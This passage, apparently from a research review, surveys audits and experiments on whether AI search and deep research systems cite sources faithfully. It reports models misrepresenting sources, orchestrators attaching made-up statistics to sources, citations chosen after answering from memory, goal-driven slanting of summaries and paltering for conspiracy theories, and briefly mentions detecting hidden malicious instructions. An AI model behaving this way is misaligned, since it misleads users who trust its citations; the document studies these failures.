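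The third score, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, measures whether the cited page supports the sentence. A sentence fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it, or leaves the judge uncertain, so a true statement with the wrong link also fails. The software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding uncited sentences in that passage, so one link at the end of a paragraph can produce several failures, even if it was meant only for the last sentence.

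Sources can be relevant to a claim without supporting it, partly because search works mainly by similarity. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a treatment reduces a symptom. A search on that claim returns papers that mention both the treatment and the symptom, whether they found a benefit, found none, or studied something else. The model has to read the papers to tell them apart. The paper also cites DeepTRACE, a separate audit in which citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across deep research systems.

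Seo and colleagues built the largest audit, CITETRACE. They asked ten search-enabled models from five companies the same 11,200 real questions, taken from 28 Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance. They downloaded the cited pages they could reach, and a small model, GPT-4o mini, graded 761,495 pairs, each consisting of a sentence and a page it cited. Its grades agreed well with those of human annotators (kappa of 0.79 or higher on every task).

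In 30.6% of pairs of a sentence and its cited page, the sentence did not faithfully reflect the page. Seo and colleagues call these distortions, but in most of them the page did not contain the claim at all. Partial distortions, such as a missing qualifier, were less common. The overall distortion rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model.

The researchers also graded whether each kind of source suited the subject. A personal blog may be fine for a cooking question but not for a medical one. They found that 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable sources, and the rate nearly doubled on topics where bad advice could harm someone's health or finances. Claude Haiku, the most faithful model, took 30.1% of its citations from unsuitable sources. GPT-5 took only 8.0% from them but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time.

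Seo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that affects all ten models. The evidence for a general trade-off is weaker than it looks from 761,495 pairs, because models from the same company behave alike. Differences between companies account for 88% of the variation in faithfulness and 96% in suitability, so the pattern rests on roughly five independent cases. It could reflect which pages each company's search engine returns. Similarly, in HalluHard, GPT tended to cite research papers that it often could not open, while Claude more often cited encyclopedias that it could read.

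Between 71% and 96% of answers, depending on the model, had at least one citation that misrepresented its source, came from an unsuitable source, or did not fit the purpose of the question. Claude Sonnet misrepresented its sources in 13.1% of citations, but because it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, 62.9% of its answers contained at least one misrepresentation. If the errors were spread randomly across answers with equal numbers of citations, that figure would be about 83%, so the errors probably cluster in certain answers.

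### What happens when an agent searches more

An agent that opens more pages has more chances to find the right one, but it also has more text to keep straight. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models and measured how many sentences passed the fact check:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
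| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

As the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, the score fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for working links and on-topic pages stayed above 92% at every depth. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, arguing that a model that combines many pages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page.

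The decline was uneven, though. More than half of GPT-5.4's loss came between 2 and 10 calls. Few serious research questions need only two calls, so 10 may be a fairer starting point. From there, Claude lost about 16 points and GPT-5.4 lost about 29, about 20 of them between 100 and 150 calls. Reports based on more searching may also be longer and contain more uncited sentences, which the scoring rule assigns to the next citation. Part of the decline could therefore reflect where the models put their links.

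The number of citations in an answer is not a good guide to whether they support it. Onweller and colleagues find that companies whose models cite more tend to score lower. In CITETRACE, however, as the number of citations per answer rose from under 5 to over 20, the share of citations that misrepresented their sources fell from 33.7% to 28.2%, while the share from unsuitable sources rose from 22.4% to 31.7%.

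### Where errors enter a deep research system

Deep research systems often use several agents, typically searchers that condense web pages, researchers that combine the results into notes, and an orchestrator that assembles the final report. Suppose one searcher correctly writes "412 patients enrolled [1]" and another writes "150 dropped out [4]". If the orchestrator merges these into one sentence and keeps only [4], the enrolment figure loses its source, even though the sentence is true.

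Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, trace sentences in the final report that their citations do not support back to the source of the error. For each sentence, a judge model looks for supporting passages in the material that the orchestrator received. If it finds too little support, the orchestrator invented something. If it finds enough, it checks whether those passages had citations and whether the orchestrator kept them. If the orchestrator made neither mistake, the judge repeats the test on the agent that wrote the passages, and continues until it finds the error or reaches an original web page.

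They applied the method to reports on 20 research tasks by three open-source systems, which in May 2026 held the top three places among open-source systems on the benchmark DeepResearch Bench:

| System | Citation recall | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

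MS-Agent's recall is low mostly because its reports sometimes cite the numbers of internal notes that the reader can't see, instead of the web pages behind them. If the shares in the table apply evenly to all the unsupported sentences, about 8% of MS-Agent's sentences contained an invention, compared with about 13% of AI-Q's, even though MS-Agent's citation recall is only half as high.

TrajectoryKit failed more seriously. Its orchestrator repeatedly attributed a precise, made-up statistic to a source that did not contain it. Hirsch and colleagues think the likely reason is that this orchestrator runs on a much smaller model than the other two systems' orchestrators do, but they did not test this by swapping the models.

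The agents made the fewest mistakes when they worked from a single document. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages had errors in 0.9% of the sampled sentences. AI-Q's searcher made errors in 3.8% of the snippets it copied from single pages, but in 62.0% of the sentences it wrote from several pages. These results fit the overload explanation better than the idea that models can't read their sources.

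The tracing is approximate. The judge's labels matched the human annotators' labels on 76% of 50 sentences (kappa 0.62), while two annotators working independently had a kappa of 0.71.

Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tried two small changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator the snippets instead of the researchers' notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. On 50 tasks, each change raised citation recall from about 64% to about 70%. The standard errors are around four points, so the gain could be partly due to chance. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the snippets and to 91.0% with the instruction.

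### Why the rates differ so much

Results on DeepResearch Bench seem to contradict most of these audits. Rao and colleagues note that systems on it have citation accuracies of 78% to 94%. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark, but the commercial models they tested scored 39% to 77%.

The results for AI-Q suggest how both could be right. Before any changes, AI-Q had 87.6% citation precision and 64.5% citation recall on DeepResearch Bench questions. The precision falls within the benchmark's range, and the recall falls within that of Onweller and colleagues. Most of AI-Q's citations were good, but many sentences that needed support had no citation or an incomplete one.

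The main audits also count different things:

| Audit | Unit | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Web address | The page doesn't load and has no archived copy | 3–13% |
| Seo and colleagues | Sentence and cited page | The sentence does not faithfully reflect the page | 30.6% |
| EBU | News answer | A significant sourcing problem | 31% |
| Onweller and colleagues, commercial models | Sentence and cited page | The page contradicts, omits or leaves the facts uncertain | 23–61% |
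| Wu and colleagues | Medical answer | At least one statement without support | 50–90% |

The closeness of CITETRACE's 30.6% and the EBU's 31% is a coincidence, because the first is a share of citations and the second is a share of whole answers, many of which contain several citations.

Pages that auditors can't open are another source of disagreement. If a checker can open 60 of 100 cited pages, and 42 of those support their claims, dropping the unopened pages gives a success rate of 70%, while counting them as failures gives 42%. Seo and colleagues could download only 58.3% of the cited addresses, and they dropped the rest. Many of the missing pages were on forums, so the true share of unsuitable sources is probably higher than they report. It is harder to guess whether the missing pages would raise or lower the share of misrepresented sources.

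Paywalls affect academic sources most. In the test by Rao and colleagues, 7% to 17% of URLs, mainly on publishers' sites, blocked automated access, although nearly all of them worked in a browser. Pages can also change between the model's visit and the check. Hirsch and colleagues avoided this by reading the text that each system had saved during its search. According to Rao and colleagues, DeepResearch Bench assumes that cited pages are retrievable, which would inflate its scores if some links were invented.

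The judges also introduce errors. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after people reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions, a small sample for a test with thousands of citations. A judge that is too strict about wording could lower every model's score by a similar amount without changing the ranking much. The rankings within an audit are therefore more reliable than the percentages, and comparing percentages between audits is not very informative.

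### Today's products

Most of the models in these audits are no longer current. The EBU tested free assistants from mid-2025, and Rao and colleagues tested deep research agents from the same year. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are more recent, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

Newer models did not always cite better in the test by Onweller and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2% on the fact check, compared with 76.8% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, scored 7 points above Sonnet 4.5. Seo and colleagues found that larger models cited only slightly better than smaller ones from the same company, if at all. The choice of sources probably depends more on the company's search engine than on the model, and a new model doesn't necessarily change the search engine.

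Researchers also often test a model through its programming interface (API), which can behave differently from the app most people use. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compared the two on questions about mental health. API responses had no citations 19.8% of the time, compared with 7.3% for the consumer products. Through the API, gpt-5.4-mini searched the web for only half the questions and cited 21 different sites in English, while ChatGPT cited 641. Google's and Perplexity's models behaved much more like their products. An API test of an OpenAI model may therefore be a poor guide to ChatGPT, even if the model is current.

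The most recent evidence covers only claims that a research question has already been studied. For *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted papers, which the models could not find, so the correct answer was no. The models made 43 claims that a cited paper answered the question fully or almost fully, and 34 of those were wrong. In one case, GPT-6 Sol said that using a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share had been substantially studied, but the paper it cited had tested different privacy settings with much more data on each user.

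That is a failure rate of 79%, but the sample was small and covered only a type of claim that is easy to overstate. The result shows that strong models still cite real, relevant papers for more than those papers establish, but not that current models get most of their citations wrong.

The same models could usually detect the error. When Zyskind asked them to check the cited papers separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. In a larger test with altered versions of published research questions, three of the models rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. A product could run this check before showing an answer, but it would have to read each cited paper again.

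## Whether the answer came from the source it cites

Reading the cited documents can show whether they support the claims, but not whether the model used them. The model may have answered from memory and then picked documents that agreed, which is called post-rationalization. Researchers test for this by changing the documents and checking whether the answer or the citation changes. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) derive two such tests from their definition of a faithful citation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of their 2024 preprint. If the relevant information in the cited document changes, the model should change its statement or rely on something else. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same.

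### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. They gave it real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages each. After it answered, they copied a short cited phrase from its answer to the end of a document that did not support the phrase, then asked the question again.

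One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then inserted a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, with "Carl Weathers" added at the end. The model gave the same answer and cited all three passages.

The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document came from an unrelated question, and 55% of the time when the answer had already cited it for another statement. The rate was highest, at 57% (273 of 476), for documents that the model had judged relevant but had not already cited.

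Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the figure is the share of tests in which a planted phrase attracted a citation, under the conditions where this happened most, rather than the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. It also excludes 226 of the 702 tests, in which the second answer no longer contained the original phrase. And a new citation does not prove that the old ones were false. In the *Rocky* example, the model may well have taken the name from the two genuine passages.

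The test does show that a few matching words are often enough for a model to cite a source. A model that already had an answer could also find a source for it by matching words.

Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the altered documents could have supplied the answers. The model reproduced the statement in 14% to 21% of cases when given only the altered document, and in 30% to 43% when given documents it had originally cited. Most altered documents therefore did not contain enough to produce the answer. But the second range is also low, which suggests the model's wording varies a lot whenever its input changes.

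### A repetition with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and required exactly one citation per sentence. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

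A model might sometimes cite the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which it does so:

Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

The first term is the share of claims for which the model cites the passage when it contains the planted words, and the second is the share when it doesn't. On Natural Questions, the question set Wallat and colleagues used, the model cited the passage for 52 of 371 claims when the words were planted and 0 of 371 when they were not. Attr is therefore 14.0% − 0%, or 14.0 percentage points.

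The control has to be zero here because Khan and Bhuyan chose a passage that the model's original answer did not cite. Removing the four words restores the original input, and they had the model always choose the most probable next word, so it repeats that answer.

The control matters more when the altered passage already has a citation for another sentence. When Khan and Bhuyan counted any citation of that passage, the model cited it in 58 of 69 cases (84%) with the plant and in all 69 without it, so Attr was −15.9 points. Attr was 13.0 points when they counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from.

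Some of these results may also have a more innocent explanation. The prompt required the model to answer using only the numbered passages, and the planted words were in the altered passage, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following the instruction. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and have not checked by hand how often it applies. It does not fully explain the Ledger case, because "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't include the role, and a better passage was available.

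### Rewards for correct answers do not fix it

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. One was Search-R1, whose reward ignores citations completely. All four models received the same passages, and the table gives Attr in percentage points:

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
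|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (questions about Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents was measurably more faithful than the base model. R-Search was slightly worse on all four sets, but only its three-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant.

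The study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about seven points. On Natural Questions, an improvement that size would halve the rate, so the study could have missed a smaller one. On RAGTruth, the base rate was only 2.9%, so a seven-point improvement was impossible. The results make a large benefit from answer-only rewards unlikely, but they don't show that the effect is zero.

The agents were also working in an unfamiliar format. They had learned to run their own searches over several steps, but here they had to write a cited answer from five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model. Khan and Bhuyan point out that their result does not rule out an effect when agents do their own searching.

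Still, it would be surprising if this training improved faithfulness, because it does not penalize an agent for attaching the wrong citation to a correct answer. Khan and Bhuyan suggest planting phrases during training and penalizing the model when its citation follows them. This would take few resources and no judge model. But the planted phrases always come at the end of a passage, and a model could learn to ignore stray words there without becoming more faithful in general.

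### Changing the fact and asking again

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, change the fact itself, much as in the first test Wallat and colleagues proposed. They find a number, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it with a false one everywhere in the passages, and ask the question again. They count the claim as coming from the documents if the model gives the false number, and from memory if it gives the original, which is no longer in its input. They discard most cases where the result is unclear.

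For example, researchers changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967 in the passages given to a model. The model wrote that Apple released the iPhone on 29 June 1967 and cited the altered passages, so its answer was wrong but faithful to its source. In another case, the altered passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. The model wrote 1037, the correct date, but cited a passage that no longer contained it.

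These are the results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions:

| Model | Parameters | Claims from memory | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 6 of 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 27 of 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 38 of 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 35 of 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 56 of 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 70 of 446 | 15.7% |

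Within the Qwen family, larger models relied on memory more often, probably because they have memorized more. But the Llama model did so more often than a Qwen model almost twice its size, so size isn't the only factor. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the documents, so readers could learn almost nothing from a citation about which kind of claim they were reading.

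The models kept the original date more often when the false date was less believable. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by only two to five years, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept the original in 4.6% of cases. The rate was 8.2% for their standard change of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for changes of 120 to 200 years. The corresponding rates for the 14-billion-parameter model were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting an impossible date is reasonable, so the figures for small changes are probably the better guide to ordinary use.

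In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave a more useful answer that reported the false value but flagged it as doubtful. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, with a note that the dates seemed unusually high and could be an error. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the documents. Without them, the model's rate would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%.

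An early version of the experiment had a mistake that roughly doubled some of the rates. The researchers had changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could still read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". They found the problem when human annotators disagreed with the automatic labels. After they fixed it, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

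### Why checking support does not reveal the origin

Even a perfect entailment check would pass a post-rationalized citation, because the document does support the claim. Abbas and colleagues tested four entailment models on their altered passages and found that none was useful for identifying claims from memory. The models averaged an AUROC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the documents.

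The experiment by Abbas and colleagues tests something slightly different from the argument above, though they see the result as confirming it. The altered passages contradict the claims from memory by giving another date, so a good checker should have rejected those citations. The poor scores suggest that these small entailment models miss changed numbers. A stronger language-model judge might do better on the altered passages, but it still couldn't determine where a claim came from when the document and the answering model's memory agree.

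### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the process that produces a citation. They gave it simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", with one short document. In one run, the document contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda"). In the other, it stated a similar fact about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document only for information it got from there, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

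They then used a method called activation patching. A model processes text through a series of layers, which pass along numbers called activations. The researchers copied activations from one run into the other and measured whether this made the model more likely to write "[", which starts a citation, or a full stop. If copying an activation changes these odds, that activation helps determine whether the model cites.

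Whether the model cited the document depended in large part on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. An early layer changed how the model represented "Uganda" in the document, and this information passed to "Uganda" in the question. Copying the activation at that second "Uganda" from one run to the other was enough to restore or prevent the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

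Citing also seems to be partly adjustable separately from accuracy. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the components they had found by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had missed, with very little effect on the accuracy of its answers. Weakening the components removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations.

They conclude that a model can produce its citation through a separate process that runs in parallel with the one that produces its answer. That would explain why a few planted words can change the citation without changing the answer. But they did not trace how the model produces the answer, so the two processes may overlap more than these results suggest.

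The experiment also let the model tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones by name alone, because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects. A harder test would include a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. If the model still cited that document, it would be stronger evidence that the model matches names without checking whether the document states the fact.

### Measuring how much a passage mattered

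If the model's own citation is unreliable, software could work out which passages affected the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this by removing random sets of sentences from the documents. For each set, it calculates how probable the original answer still is, without generating a new one.

They then fit a simple formula to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

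Here p is the probability of the original answer, b is a constant, and each v is 1 if its sentence is present and 0 if it isn't. Each weight w is the sentence's influence score. Suppose the answer "412" has a probability of 0.9 with all the documents present, and the sentence reporting enrolment has a weight of 3. Removing that sentence divides the odds by about 20, so the probability falls to about 0.31.

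The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the documents had 98 sentences, but 32 random removals were enough to identify the two sentences that mattered most.

Influence scores can trace a mistake to its source, which a support check can't do. If the assistant misreads 412 as 421, no sentence supports the claim, but the score can still identify the sentence the assistant misread. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the method to find malicious instructions hidden in documents, and it ranked the hidden text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

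Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turn the same idea into a reward for citing. A good citation should be necessary, meaning the answer becomes less probable without the cited text, and sufficient, meaning the answer stays probable with only that text. The two parts combine into

reward = log p(answer | only the cited text) − log p(answer | everything except the cited text)

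If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1, the reward is about 1.95. If the model already knows the answer, the probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.75, and the reward is about 0.06.

Chuang and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model propose up to ten citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. They also trained the model to prefer high-reward citations, and the two steps together raised its citation F1 from 73.8 to 79.1. But GPT-4o calculated that score by judging whether the cited text supported the statement, so the gain shows better support and does not directly show that more statements came from the text they cite. The method also has no minimum reward, so it can attach the best available citation to an answer that came entirely from the model's memory.

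Both methods have trouble with repeated information. If an abstract and a full paper both give the figure 412, removing either one changes little, so both can look unimportant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem with statements that follow from earlier ones. If an answer says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age may get no source because the model can derive it from the previous sentence. ContextCite also takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer.

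Abbas and colleagues tested whether ContextCite could identify which claims the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had made from memory. Its AUROC was 0.507, no better than chance. The best methods they tested compared the model's predictions for only the disputed number, with and without the documents, and had an average AUROC of about 0.79 across six models. Even so, at most 45% of the claims these methods flagged were from memory, so a product using them would flag more citations wrongly than correctly.

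The poor result for ContextCite may partly reflect a disagreement over what "came from the document" means. Suppose a model can state that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 without seeing a passage that gives the same date. The model still writes 1037 if researchers delete the passage, so the passage seems unnecessary. But it may write a different date if they change the one in the passage, so the passage seems to determine the answer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 of the values without documents, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases. When memory and a document could each produce an answer, there may be no single fact about which one it came from.

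### Why the rates differ, and what they say about current models

The planting and replacement experiments give very different figures partly because they count different things:

| Study | Change to the documents | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallat and colleagues | A phrase planted in a relevant, uncited passage | The model cites the passage, possibly along with others | 57% |
| Khan and Bhuyan, base model | The same | The passage gets the sentence's only citation | 3–15% |
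| Abbas and colleagues | A number replaced in every passage | The answer keeps the original number | 1–16% |

The first two studies used the same question set and the same kind of planted text, yet got 57% and 14%. One likely reason is that Command R+ could cite several passages for a statement, and cited three on average, so it could add the altered passage without dropping a genuine one. Qwen had to choose between them. The models also differ greatly in size and training, and Khan and Bhuyan did not exclude answers that failed to repeat the planted phrase. These results don't show how much each difference contributed.

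Abbas and colleagues add that the 57% figure comes from a condition designed to provoke the behavior. They also suspect that other experiments that replace facts overstate the problem if the original fact is still visible somewhere, as it was in the titles in their own experiment.

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Command R+ is larger but dates from 2024, and none of these experiments included a current model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Looking inside a model requires access that those companies don't give to the public. But researchers could run the replacement test on commercial models, because it only requires editing the passages and asking again.

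Larger models may be able to answer more questions from memory. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) reports that one DeepSeek model answered 36.7% of 3,869 benchmark questions exactly right without any documents, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 18.6%. But better models may also be more likely to disclose conflicts with their sources, as the largest Qwen2.5 model did with the *Jersey Shore* date.

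Studies of live search give some indirect evidence about newer systems. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), at most about 5% of the web addresses that agents cited came from memory instead of the search results. However, the agents may not have read the pages they cited. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models answered between 2.6% and 76.0% of questions from the short extracts in the search results, without opening any page. Those answers were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.7% when the model had opened a page.

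### Does the reader need to know?

A reader might reasonably object that it doesn't matter where the answer came from as long as the cited source supports it. The doctor wants to know how many patients the trial enrolled, and paper [1] gives the number. People also add references for things they already know, and few readers would call a textbook misleading because its author looked up a citation after writing the sentence.

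This objection seems right for a single fact that the reader looks up, but it is weaker if the source might change. Suppose the journal corrects the enrolment figure from 412 to 421 and the doctor runs the assistant again. A model that relies on the paper will report 421, but one that relies on memory may still report 412 and cite the corrected paper. The doctor found this citation accurate last time and so has little reason to check it again.

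A citation requirement is also a weaker constraint on misrepresentation for readers who never open the source. Wallat and colleagues want citations to let people judge an answer by the credibility of the documents behind it, which works only if those documents shaped the answer. It is uncertain how much readers rely on citations this way, and Wallat and colleagues say the question needs a user study.

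Where an answer came from matters most when no single passage settles the question, such as which of the twelve trials deserves the most weight. If the model favored one trial from memory and then found passages that supported that choice, every citation could be accurate even though the other eleven trials had no effect on the conclusion.

As a remedy, Wallat and colleagues propose listing "model memory" as a source when the model isn't using a document. *CiteEval* (2025) similarly instructs human annotators to mark a fact with the citation number 0 if they can't find it in the passages, the question or the rest of the answer. But annotators can do this only for facts that are missing from the documents. If the model produces 412 from memory and paper [1] also contains 412, only the model could add the label, and the doctor couldn't check whether it was right.

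## How accurate citations can still mislead

Citation checks judge one statement at a time, but an answer whose citations are all accurate and faithful can still mislead as a whole, for example through what it leaves out.

Here is an invented example. Ten trials of equal size have compared a drug with a placebo. In three of them, patients who took the drug improved by 20 points more on a symptom scale. In the other seven, the drug made no difference. A doctor asks whether the drug works, and an AI assistant replies:

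> The Boston trial found a 20-point improvement over placebo [1]. The Lyon trial found a 20-point improvement over placebo [2]. The Osaka trial found a 20-point improvement over placebo [3].

Each paper fully supports its sentence, so citation recall and citation precision are both 1. The doctor will probably expect an improvement of about 20 points, but the average across all ten trials is (3 × 20 + 7 × 0) / 10, or 6 points. A checker that compares each sentence with its cited paper can't detect the seven missing trials. The answer also reads the same whether the search returned only three trials or the assistant read all ten and dropped seven.

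To catch the problem, a checker needs a list of the evidence that the answer could have included. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, measure the balance of an answer's selection as

share of favorable facts included − share of adverse facts included

If each trial counts as one fact, the assistant's answer scores 3/3 − 0/7 = 1, the most one-sided score possible in the drug's favor. An answer that reports all ten trials and one that reports none both score 0, so a checker would also have to measure how much of the evidence the answer covers.

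### Selection and lost context in medical answers

In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, a 2025 position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Wong, Ali and colleagues argue that AI search products often mislead patients without inventing anything. They sent 178 health queries to Google's AI Overviews and to Perplexity. GPT-4o labeled the responses, and the researchers checked some of its labels.

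Some queries concerned 13 diagnoses that the medical literature largely treats as controversial. When the query was just the name of the diagnosis, Google and Perplexity always mentioned the controversy. When the query was for the symptoms, Google did so in 56% of cases and Perplexity in 69%. A person who asks for the symptoms probably already believes that the disease exists, and so needs the warning most.

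The wording of a question also affected which sources the products cited. Wong and colleagues asked each product why each of 28 medical procedures was safe, and then why it was dangerous. For each pair of answers, they divided the number of pages cited in both by the number of distinct pages cited in either. This overlap averaged 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. If every answer cited ten pages, that would mean about three shared pages for Google and five for Perplexity. Some difference is reasonable because the questions differ, but a patient deciding whether to have a procedure needs both sets of evidence.

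Answers about complications usually left out how rare they are. Google gave statistics on this for 4% of the queries and Perplexity for 5%. Google mentioned the benefits of the procedure for 6% and Perplexity for 10%.

A cited statement can also lose a qualification that changes its meaning. One answer said that many patients choose a double mastectomy, the removal of both breasts, for personal reasons such as wanting to avoid cancer returning. According to the cited source, the operation has no preventive advantage over less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with specific mutations. Another answer reported a "significant increase" for a rise from 10.3% to 11.6%. In the source, "significant" meant statistically significant, but a patient could easily think the increase was large.

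Weak sources can mislead even when the answer reports them accurately. Wong and colleagues found answers that cited paid advertisements for a medication without identifying them as advertisements. Another answer, about transgender medicine for teenagers, cited the American College of Pediatricians without explaining that it is a socially conservative advocacy group. Unsuitable sources were also common in CITETRACE, and a support check passes them if the page contains the claim.

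One objection is that a search product should answer the question the user asked. A patient who asks about complications may already know the benefits, and extra information makes the answer longer and harder to use. Wong and colleagues reply that people tend to search for confirmation of what they already believe, and that knowing more about health doesn't fully prevent this. The objection seems reasonable for benefits but weak for complication rates, since almost anyone who asks about complications would want to know how common they are.

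The percentages describe two products as they were around the start of 2025, and both have probably changed since. The researchers also designed the queries to expose these problems, so the rates for ordinary health searches may be lower.

### Misleading with true statements

Wong and colleagues' examples mostly look like side effects of answering a question too literally. A company that deploys a model may also want its customers to reach a particular conclusion. Giannouris and colleagues tested how such a goal affects a model's summaries. Each of their 160 scenarios contains six facts about something like an insurance plan, three favorable and three adverse. The model summarizes them once under a neutral instruction and once in a role such as an enrollment specialist whose program wants more families to join. The model is never asked to hide or distort anything.

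When given a goal, the 12 models and model settings that they tested still included 98.9% of the favorable facts and 98.5% of the adverse ones in their summaries. But favorable facts moved significantly further ahead of adverse ones in 11 of the 12, and the wording became significantly more favorable in all 12. In one summary, an $8,900 limit on a family's yearly costs became "just $8,900", and a lack of coverage outside the plan's network became an "emergency safety net". A support check would probably pass "just $8,900" because the number is right.

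Two annotators then compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones had a goal behind them. They picked out the summary with the goal 56% of the time in the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, and 14% of the time in the 25 pairs with the lowest, as giving a more favorable impression than the evidence warranted.

JANUS is an easy test for omission, though, because a model has little reason to cut anything from a list of six short facts. An assistant condensing ten trials into a paragraph must leave something out, and a goal might affect what it drops.

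Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how much accurate claims can mislead people. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue for it. An automatic fact-check rated 91% of these theories false. GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers also told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and belief rose by 4.55 points.

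The instruction thus removed more than 60% of the effect, partly because GPT-4o did not argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations, and those conversations lowered belief. When it did argue for the theory, the effect was 64% of the original. A few remaining false claims may explain some of this, but belief still rose by about five points in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, using true statements to create a false impression.

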